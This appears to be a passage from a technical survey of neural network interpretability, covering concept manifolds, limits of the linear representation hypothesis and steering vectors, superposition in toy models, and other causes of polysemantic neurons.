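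Addition does not work *within* a circle, though. On a perfect circle of seven days, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to a vector that points exactly at Tuesday. Steering in a straight line from Monday to Thursday has a similar problem, because the halfway point is only 0.22 times as far from the center as either day and so only weakly represents any day.

A circle is one kind of manifold, which here means a smooth curve or surface on which nearby points represent similar values. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds*, found curved shapes for age, temperature, day and color in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. The colors formed a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around it. When the researchers moved activations step by step from the average vector for one value to the average vector for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the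 model's word probabilities changed smoothly. They propose a formula in which an activation vector is the sum of one point from each active manifold. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

A curve also lets a model read more from a concept with dot products. If years lay along a straight line, a dot product with any fixed direction could only rise or fall steadily with the year, so it couldn't be high for the 1980s and low before and after. If the line bends through several dimensions, some directions can give that pattern. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) uses this fact to find the curves. An ordinary probe is trained to predict a fixed target, such as the year, while Modell's probe also learns which functions of the year a linear readout can predict well. On 29,503 songs, films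 and books from 1950 to 2020, it found functions that roughly separate the decades in Llama 2 7B, and the model represented some functions more precisely than the year itself. Adding vectors that trace the curve could push the model towards a chosen release year.

Modell considers such manifolds compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, while Bhalla and colleagues put them outside its scope. Their disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both assume that the model adds up the contributions of different concepts. Either way, moving an activation vector far in one direction can take it off the curve, to a point that corresponds to no value of the concept. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with a single latent is often brittle.

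### Storing information by size

A more serious exception comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a single activation vector forward. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens. The networks stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude rather than giving each position its own direction, so the positions have no separate subspaces. The number 472 similarly stores three digits on one axis, and reading its middle digit requires removing the 400 first, which multiplying by a constant cannot do.

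This refutes the strong form for neural networks in general. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the networks were small, the task was artificial, and the architecture was different. Transformers also rescale their activation vectors, which makes it harder to store information in a vector's size alone. The LessWrong post *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports that language models encode concepts mainly in the angle of the activation vector.

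Rescaling activations to a fixed length also limits how much a concept can be intensified by scaling its vector. Adding a concept vector of length 5 to a perpendicular activation vector of length 10, then rescaling the sum to length 1, gives a component of 0.45 along the concept direction. Concept vectors of length 10, 20 and 40 give 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97. The component keeps rising, but each doubling adds less than the one before.

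### One vector, four behaviors

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University used gradient descent to search for steering vectors in common language models. He optimized the vectors to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty on excessive changes to the model's output probabilities.

One experiment tested whether scaling a vector changes the intensity of a concept. Hewitt learned a single vector *v* and four strengths, one for each of four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, as judged by a language model. Adding *v* at one strength produced only the first behavior, and each other strength produced a different one. If a vector's length represented intensity, a longer *v* should have produced more of the same behavior.

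The other experiment tested whether adding vectors combines their effects. Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Someone who tested the two vectors only separately would have had no reason to expect this.

Both results are possible because the layers after the added vector are nonlinear. Hewitt's earlier note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* names their MLPs and rescaling steps as the main causes.

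One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent searched a space with thousands of dimensions for a vector with odd properties, and the result need not tell us anything about the directions the model uses on ordinary text. Hewitt sees no reason to call difference-of-means vectors or sparse autoencoder directions more natural than optimized ones. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd too, and optimized vectors steer better while harming text quality less. Hewitt invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and grants that such a definition may exist.

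A vector can be very good at causing a behavior without being the model's own representation of it, so steering quality does not answer the objection. A direction could be defined as natural if activations on ordinary text vary along it, over the same range of lengths, when the concept varies. Difference-of-means vectors partly meet this standard because they connect two averages of activations that the model produced, while optimized vectors have no such link to ordinary activations. But a difference of means can include other concepts, and a large enough multiple of it also leaves the normal range.

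Hewitt's results are compatible with perfectly linear storage. For example, a model could store concepts A, B and C along perpendicular directions. Its later layers could then produce a concept's behavior once the reading along its direction reaches 1, with B overriding A, and C overriding both.

| Vector added | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × (A + 0.5 B) | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | A |
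| 3 × (A + 0.5 B) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | B |
| A + 0.6 C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | A |
| B + 0.6 C | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | B |
| Sum of the previous two | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | C |

In this made-up model, each concept has its own direction and its reading scales exactly, yet one direction produces two behaviors and a sum produces an unrelated third. Nobody has shown that real models work this way. But the example means Hewitt's experiments are strong evidence about how later layers respond to added vectors and much weaker evidence about how models store concepts. Hewitt also says the experiments do not rule out that some directions are truly linear.

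They do undermine the common inference that if adding a vector produces a behavior, the vector must be the model's direction for that behavior, and so does other work. A LessWrong author, jacob g w, found many different vectors that produce very similar behavior in one model, and they cannot all be *the* direction for it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla used sparse autoencoders to break steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into latents. The vectors were made with four methods at five layers, and the latent for the right concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The autoencoders may explain part of this failure, since their latents need not match the model's own features either.

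*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines tests that match a network's activations to the variables of a simpler algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps between the two. If they dropped this restriction and allowed arbitrarily powerful maps, then under mild assumptions they could match any network to any algorithm, so they would learn nothing about the network from a successful match.

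## Superposition: storing more concepts than there are dimensions

A model that stores more features than it has dimensions has to put up with interference, the false signals that features with overlapping directions cause in each other's readouts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to watch superposition develop. The case that it also happens in large models rests on five premises:

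1. There are more useful features than a layer has dimensions.
2. Models represent features as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis says.
3. Each feature is sparse (rarely active).
4. When features are sparse, storing an extra one improves a model's predictions more than the added interference harms them.
5. Training finds arrangements that exploit this.

If all five are true, trained models store more features than they have dimensions. Some neurons must then be polysemantic, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

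Elhage and colleagues support premises 1 and 3 by pointing out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. There are a great many such people, and a dimension reserved for one of them would go unused almost all the time. But the evidence for these premises consists of examples rather than counts, because nobody has a full list of a large model's features. Premises 4 and 5 are easier to test, because researchers can build a small model and choose its features themselves.

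### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

In a plane with two perpendicular unit vectors, any third unit vector has a dot product of at least 0.71 with one of them, ignoring the sign. Spaces with more dimensions can hold more vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other. There, the dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of many small products, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. In *m* dimensions its typical size is 1/√*m*, or 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

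If we let any two directions overlap by up to a small amount ε, the number of directions that fit in *m* dimensions grows exponentially with *m*. Suppose we draw *N* random directions. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2e^(−*m*ε²/2), and there are fewer than *N*²/2 pairs. If *N* is e^(*m*ε²/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than one, so at least one draw must have no such pairs. In 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions for ε = 0.1 and more than 10¹⁷ for ε = 0.2.

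These numbers overstate how many features a model can use, because interference adds up. If *k* features are active at once, all with strength one and random directions, the false signal in another feature's readout has a typical size of √(*k*/*m*). In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.05 for 10 active features but 0.49 for 1,000, about half as strong as a real feature. Adding features of a given rarity also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed sparsity, the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the width of the layer, though more features fit per dimension when they are rarer.

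The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read out. Shi and colleagues compare guarantees for two methods of recovering any combination of *k* active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng proved that with one fixed linear map, the width has to grow nearly as fast as *k*². If a procedure instead searches for the sparsest combination of directions that adds up to the activation vector, the width has to grow only about as fast as *k*. The next layer of a network cannot run such a search, at least not in one step, because it uses linear maps and simple nonlinear functions. The toy model's readout uses the same operations.

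### A toy model that learns to share dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list *x* of *n* made-up features. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix *W* compresses the list into *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*, where *m* is smaller than *n*. Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature *i*. The model then reconstructs the list:

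*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

To read feature *i*, in other words, the model takes the dot product of *h* with *W*ᵢ, adds a learned constant *b*ᵢ (the bias), and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimize

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ determines how much an error in feature *i* costs.

Without the ReLU, superposition never appeared. The model stored only the *m* most important features in its *m* dimensions, however sparse the features were. The version with a ReLU did the same when features were always active, but stored more as they became sparser. With two dimensions and five features of different importance, it stored the two most important at right angles when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

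The change is sudden, and an example with two features and one dimension shows why. Shi and colleagues consider a case where each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability *p*. The model can store the first feature and always guess the average, *p*, for the second, which gives an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Or it can store the features in opposite directions, so that the stored value *h* is the first minus the second. ReLU(*h*) then gives the first feature and ReLU(−*h*) gives the second. Both outputs are correct unless both features are on, when they cancel and both outputs are zero, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². Sharing the dimension is therefore better when *p* is below one third.

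If an error in the second feature counts only *I* times as much as one in the first, with *I* below 1, sharing is better when *p* < *I*/(1 + 2*I*). For a feature one tenth as important as the other, *p* has to be below about 8%. As *p* falls below this threshold, the second feature's weight in the better solution jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and found one both in calculations and in trained models. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout of *h* explains only half of the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

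Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated the basic results. The Redwood team also found that the boundaries between storing, sharing and dropping look quite different with other activation functions, so the exact thresholds probably do not carry over to other networks.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, regular shapes appeared. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

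*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has *D* = 1. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each of which matches a shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
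| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, groups of features occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in their own group. They suspect that this pattern is partly peculiar to the toy model.

### Five features in a pentagon

Five directions of length one are spaced at equal angles around a circle and numbered in order. The table gives the readouts before the bias and the ReLU.

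| Feature | Direction | Readout, only 1 on | Readout, 1 and 3 on | Readout, 1 and 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 2 | (0.31, 0.95) | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| 3 | (−0.81, 0.59) | −0.81 | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| 4 | (−0.81, −0.59) | −0.81 | −0.50 | −1.62 |
| 5 | (0.31, −0.95) | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is on, the ReLU removes the two negative readouts, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. That bias would also lower the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Making all the directions longer compensates for this: with a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others. Weak features still come out too low. A feature at half strength gives 0.28 instead of 0.5.

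When features 1 and 3 are on together, the readout is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is off. With the longer directions and the bias, the output is 0 for features 1 and 3 and 0.45 for feature 2. A better readout could not fix this, because feature 2 alone, at a strength of 0.62, would produce the same activation vector, (0.19, 0.59).

The pentagon's usefulness therefore depends on how often such collisions happen. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only 10% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 84% do.

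The pentagon also shows why a linear readout is not enough. On the five inputs that have a single feature fully on, a model that stores two features perfectly and outputs zero for the rest has a total squared error of 3. Without a ReLU and a bias, the interference in the pentagon adds up to 7.5. No other arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane does better, since Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m* for *d* unit vectors in *m* dimensions. Dropping the surplus features gives an error of only *d* − *m*, which is always less. A ReLU removes all negative interference, which reduces the pentagon's error to 0.95, and a suitable vector length and bias remove the rest.

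The shape changes when the features differ in sparsity. Elhage and colleagues kept four features active 5% of the time and made a fifth sparser, and its neighbors moved towards it. When the fifth feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the best solution switched to arranging the other four in two opposite pairs and leaving the fifth out.

### When features occur together

The calculations so far assume that features are independent, but words and concepts in real text are not. Elhage and colleagues also trained models on pairs of features that were always active together. The models placed such pairs at right angles when there was room and side by side otherwise. The pentagon suggests why they would be side by side, since neighbors 1 and 2 both still read high when they are active together, while 1 and 3 nearly cancel. When the features were less sparse, each pair's two directions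 merged into one. Features that were never active together tended to get opposite directions.

In these experiments interference is still mostly harmful, but Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that it can help when features are correlated. Suppose two features are always on or off together, and a model stores both in a single dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. The readout of each is then 0.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. When both are on, each reads 1, with half of that reading coming from the other feature, so the readings are perfect without a ReLU.

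Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in **linear superposition** if its direction overlaps with others but a linear readout still recovers it to some chosen accuracy. It is in **non-linear superposition** if only a nonlinear readout can do so, as with features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. (Their definition asks for overlapping directions, not for more features than dimensions, so it is somewhat broader than the usual one.)

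Weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks all weights, favors the linear kind. In the two-feature example, its squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 for two separate directions of length one. More generally, the squared weights of a code that relies on correlations can total only *m*, the number of dimensions, while those of a code that gives each of *d* features a direction of length one total *d*.

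To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model to compress and reconstruct 1.6 million lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back.

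The months formed a circle, like those Engels and colleagues found in language models. In the Wikipedia text, "January" appears with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and falls with distance, the two strongest patterns of difference among the months are a sine and a cosine wave over the year. A code with room for only two patterns keeps these, and each month's values on the two patterns place it on a circle. A linear readout recovered the months with an *R*² of 0.98 (1 would be perfect), although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

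The direction for "Christmas" was close to those of the months it appears with, so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to that reading nearly canceled, so a list of months was not misread as "Christmas".

Helpful interference and filtering by the ReLU can both affect the same word. "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly separate direction, and the model barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. The model did much better on real passages, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. With an *R*² cutoff of 0.5, a model with 800 dimensions had the 522 most frequent words in linear superposition and 4,073 others in non-linear superposition. Fewer words were in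 linear superposition than there were dimensions, so this model relied mostly on non-linear superposition to represent more words than it had dimensions.

This complicates the goal of separating concepts. If a model recognizes "Christmas" partly from "December" because the two occur together in text, amplifying "December" will also amplify "Christmas" to some extent, but removing the overlap would make the model worse at recognizing Christmas.

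Circles can also form without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The inputs were uncorrelated, but the numbers still formed circles because the network needed their sines and cosines to compute the answer. When the researchers kept only the directions that encode these sines and cosines, blanking over 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. When they blanked the sine and cosine directions instead, it fell to 3%. Language models both read about months and do calendar arithmetic, so correlations, computation or both could explain their circles.

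### Computing with shared neurons

Storing features in superposition is only useful if later layers can work with them. Unpacking the features before each computation would take at least one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can instead compute with shared neurons, by training it to output the absolute value of each feature. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), two neurons are enough for one feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features without sharing. They gave 40 neurons 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were active 30% of the time, each neuron still handled a single feature. At 1%, many neurons handled one feature and others handled several. At 0.1%, all the neurons were highly polysemantic, but the network still computed useful approximations.

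One trick found in a trained network uses unequal weights to move interference to where the network can remove it. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − ½*x*₂) and sends half of its activation to the first output and twice its activation to the second. If *x*₂ is −1, the second output correctly gets 1, and the first gets only a small error of 0.25. If *x*₁ is 1, the first output correctly gets 1, but the second gets an error of 4. Another neuron pushes the second output strongly downwards whenever *x*₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

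The limits on how much a network can compute this way are tighter than the limits on how much it can store. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about yes-or-no features of which only a few are active at once. Storing *d* of these features takes a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of *d*. Computing *d* new ones, each of which is on when two particular inputs are on, takes a width of at least about √(*d* log *d*) if the same architecture must be able to handle any assignment of input pairs to outputs. This is because specifying such an assignment takes about log *d* bits per output, or *d* log *d* bits in total, and a few layers of width *m* have only about *m*² weights to store them.

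A single fixed task can need less. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that computes this "and" function for every pair of inputs at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons that receive both inputs in a pair estimates the function for that pair. Other active inputs cause errors, but these mostly average out if few inputs are on at once. They proved that such weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also found that suitable random layers already make the function readable for every pair, so a probe's success in reading it does not show that a model learned to compute it.

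Evidence from trained networks is mixed and easy to misread. Shi and colleagues describe an example. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network had a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others. This looked like computation in superposition, but Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the setup had accidentally mixed some of the features' values into the targets. When they removed this mixing, the advantage disappeared.

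Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on clean targets. With squared error as the loss, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised errors to the fourth power instead, the network shared its neurons, with 5 to 7 neurons for each feature and 10 to 12 features for each neuron. The fourth power gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of one half, but under the fourth power it adds four times as much as those four combined. Language models train on a different loss from either of these, so neither result directly predicts what they do.

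### A proposed link to scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is part of the reason.

They used nearly the same toy model, but made some features more frequent than others. To vary the amount of superposition, they changed the weight decay. With strong decay, only the most frequent features kept a direction. When they reversed the decay, so that directions grew towards length one, nearly all features kept one. (Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay encourages linear superposition, but their features were correlated. Independent features cannot contribute to each other's readings, so shrinking the weights just removes the rare ones.)

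With little superposition, the loss comes from the features that the model leaves out, so it depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If the frequency of the *i*-th most frequent feature is proportional to 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with the width *m* as 1/*m*^(α−1). With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. Squared dot products between many directions in *m* dimensions average about 1/*m*, so the loss also falls as 1/*m*. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency patterns, though not when a few features were far more frequent than the rest.

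To compare this with real models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature, and the vector the model stores for it at the output as that feature's direction. In four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, the average squared overlap of these vectors fell roughly as 1/*m*. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/*m*^α and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

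The match is suggestive, but several things weaken it as evidence. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the measured overlaps do not show that training arranged the vectors in any special way. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the output vectors, not the intermediate layers, where most of the features that interest researchers would be. Larger models are also usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues assume that the part of the loss due to depth shrinks at a similar rate, and they expect depth to matter more in models beyond 70 billion weights. In another toy model they cite, the loss is also proportional to 1/*m*, but because many noisy parts do the same job and their errors average out. Changing the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping its size fixed would be more informative than fitting another exponent.

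Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition to get better performance from smaller models. Even if this works, it would probably make individual neurons harder to interpret.

### From toy models to large ones

In a toy model, researchers know the features because they defined them, and they can see every direction in *W*. Nobody has that information for a large language model. The closest exception is token vectors, which must overlap in GPT-2 because it has far more tokens than dimensions. For the more abstract features in the middle layers, researchers infer superposition from the premises and from indirect evidence.

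Elhage and colleagues list several such signs. Large networks have both clean and mixed neurons, often in the same layer, as the toy models do. In the image classifier InceptionV1, mixed neurons become more common in later layers, as one would expect if features become more specific with depth and therefore rarer. In language models, neurons in the first MLP block are often extremely polysemantic, possibly because this block distinguishes the meanings of a token, such as "die" in English and German, and each meaning is rare. These observations fit superposition, but mixed neurons can have other causes. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the presence of both clean and mixed neurons to carry over to real networks, but they are much less sure about the polygons.

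Comparing models provides another kind of evidence for superposition. If two models store the same features in different overlapping directions, their activation vectors will look less alike than their features are. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved this for several standard measures of similarity in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They then trained sparse autoencoders on pretrained image and language models and found that the models' latents were more alike than their raw activations, as superposition predicts. This evidence depends on the autoencoders having found the models' own features, which is hard to check.

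Superposition might also help explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a model fail. If many features overlap a little with an important one, an attacker can change each of them slightly and produce a large false signal in the important feature's readout. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. The evidence from larger networks is less consistent. Shi and colleagues describe one study that estimated fewer features in networks trained to resist attacks and another that found the number could increase. The two studies used different indirect measures.

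Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition than ordinary ones, a prediction researchers could test on current architectures. These models run only some blocks of neurons for each token, so a rarely needed neuron takes little computation. That reduces the advantage of sharing neurons. Shi and colleagues searched the literature and found no direct test.

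## Causes of mixed neurons other than superposition

A layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but a layer with spare neurons can have them too, for example when its code is rotated relative to the neurons. The remedy depends on the cause. Widening a layer relieves a shortage of dimensions, but it doesn't help separate two concepts that always occur together in the training data.

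### Features that land on the same neuron by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes a cause called incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so each feature happens to have a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. Training can increase this difference until that neuron alone represents the feature. If two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, both start with their strongest connection to the same neuron, that neuron can end up representing both even though other neurons are free.

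Their toy model resembles the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but it has at least as many neurons as features, and training penalizes the total size of the activations. If we ignore interference between features, a positive weight *w* changes at each step in proportion to

(1 − *s*)*w* − λ

where *s* is the sum of the feature's squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term is larger for larger weights, while the second is the same for all of them. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.3 on two neurons, so that *s* is 0.45. The formula gives +0.13 for the larger weight and −0.035 for the smaller one. The gap widens until only one neuron is left. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the activations can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

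In a layer with *m* neurons, any two features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting on the same neuron. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* features, so the expected number of pairs that start on the same neuron is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, even though the layer has ten times as many neurons as features.

About half of these collisions disappear during training. If both features have weights of the same sign on the shared neuron, each causes a false signal in the other's output, and training removes one of them from the neuron. If the signs differ, the two features form an opposite pair, like those in the previous section, and continue to share the neuron even though the layer has enough neurons to separate them. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about *n*²/4*m*. Lecomte and colleagues trained the model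 with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest layer and 4 for the largest, and the results followed it closely.

Each training input to these networks contained only one feature. If dogs and airplanes sometimes appeared together, they would cancel each other out, so training would favor separating them. Most unrelated concepts rarely occur together in real data, but the formula does not give the number of collisions that would remain if they sometimes did.

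One way to distinguish chance collisions from superposition is to widen the layer. Superposition is unnecessary once every feature can have its own neuron, but chance collisions only gradually become rarer. With 256 features, it takes more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons below one. If the collisions are due to chance, retraining from different random weights should also change which features share a neuron. This is a weaker test, because the same can happen with features in superposition. The widening test is hard to apply to a large language model because nobody knows how many features it has.

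### Concepts that occur together

Training can teach a network to separate two concepts only through inputs that contain one without the other. Suppose 10% of the images in a collection show a white coat or a stethoscope, and 98% of those show both. Using a single neuron for both concepts then causes errors on only one image in 500. A second neuron would correct those errors, but weight decay penalizes the extra weights it needs. If that penalty outweighs the small gain, the network keeps the shared neuron, no matter how many other neurons are free. This explains neurons that mix related concepts better than it explains neurons that mix unrelated ones.

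*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives conditions under which simple networks should give each variable its own neurons, if activity cannot be negative and higher activity uses more energy. The conditions depend on which combinations of extreme values can occur, so correlation is not always the relevant statistic. Suppose two variables each range from −1 to 1. A neuron for one of them needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from becoming negative. A neuron for their sum needs a constant of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once. If the sum never falls below −1, a constant of 1 is enough, so the mixed neuron uses less energy than it would with a constant of 2.

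*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about sparse autoencoder latents. In its theory, mixing depends on how often two concepts are active together, not on whether they are positively correlated. For example, two independent concepts that are each active on 90% of inputs are uncorrelated, but both are active on 81% of inputs.

Clean neurons can also merely look mixed, as in the earlier example of glasses and age, and the cause may be a variable that nobody measured. *Range, not Independence* trained small recurrent networks to report the displacement to each of three objects as an agent moved through many rooms. A neuron for the third object carried no further information about the other two once their positions were known. But an experimenter who knew about only those two would have seen the third object's neurons respond to both, because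 the objects' positions were related.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem in language models, where inputs about different concepts may contain the same word. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" can seem to respond to both rivers and finance. Testing it on "shore" and "lender" would show whether it responds to the meanings or only to the word.

Researchers can test whether correlation caused a real mixture by retraining the network at the same width on data in which the two concepts vary separately. A mixture caused by correlation should then disappear. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes a related experiment on small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Gradually adding back a missing type of sequence could reduce the entanglement of the corresponding feature with others. The data therefore affects mixing even at a fixed width.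 This does not rule out superposition, because superposition also tends to give frequent features more room than rare ones.

### Codes that combine parts

Some neurons look mixed because people describe the input in larger units than the model uses. Suppose a model has three neurons for colors and three for shapes, which together can represent nine objects. The neuron for red responds to red circles, red squares and red triangles. If someone treats each of the nine objects as a single concept, every neuron will seem to respond to three concepts. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this kind of code "composition" and distinguishes it from superposition, although both use several neurons to represent an object.

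The two codes generalize differently. If a model with a compositional code learns that red circles are hot by using the red neuron, it will also predict that red triangles are hot, even if its training data included none. If each of the nine objects has its own direction in superposition, the model may have to learn separately that each red object is hot.

Superposition, in return, allows the next layer to compute some things that composition does not. Suppose a linear readout should be high for red circles and blue squares, but low for red squares and blue circles. In the compositional code, the readout for an object is the weight for its color plus the weight for its shape. The readouts for the first two objects then have the same total as those for the last two:

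(red + circle) + (blue + square) = (red + square) + (blue + circle)

If color and shape have separate directions, no choice of weights can make the readouts for red circles and blue squares both higher than those for red squares and blue circles. If each combination of color and shape has its own direction, the next layer can add the readouts for red circles and blue squares, with some interference.

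One test for a compositional code is whether replacing a circle with a square changes the activation vector in the same way for red and blue objects. With nine separate directions, the two changes would generally differ.

A computation may also call for mixtures. For example, a network can multiply *x* and *y* by using

*xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4

with several neurons that together approximate each square. Each neuron responds to both *x* and *y*, although there are only two quantities to represent. One could argue that *x* + *y* and *x* − *y* are the network's real features, and that its neurons are mixed only from the point of view of someone looking for *x* and *y*.

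### Same picture, different network

Mixing may also depend on the route training takes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that produce the same picture in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Each network draws only one picture, taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center as input and outputting the pixel's color. Recording a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel gives a second picture, which shows everything the neuron does.

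One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures generated by neural networks. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the parents' networks, which started small and occasionally gained neurons. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. To make the other network, they randomized the weights in this architecture and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the same picture. They made pairs for pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

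The evolved and trained networks produced skulls that looked the same, but their neurons showed different patterns. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network caused meaningless distortions. In the evolved apple network, one weight changed only the angle of the stem, whereas weights in the trained version that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

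Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because concepts that should be independent affect each other. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce both problems.

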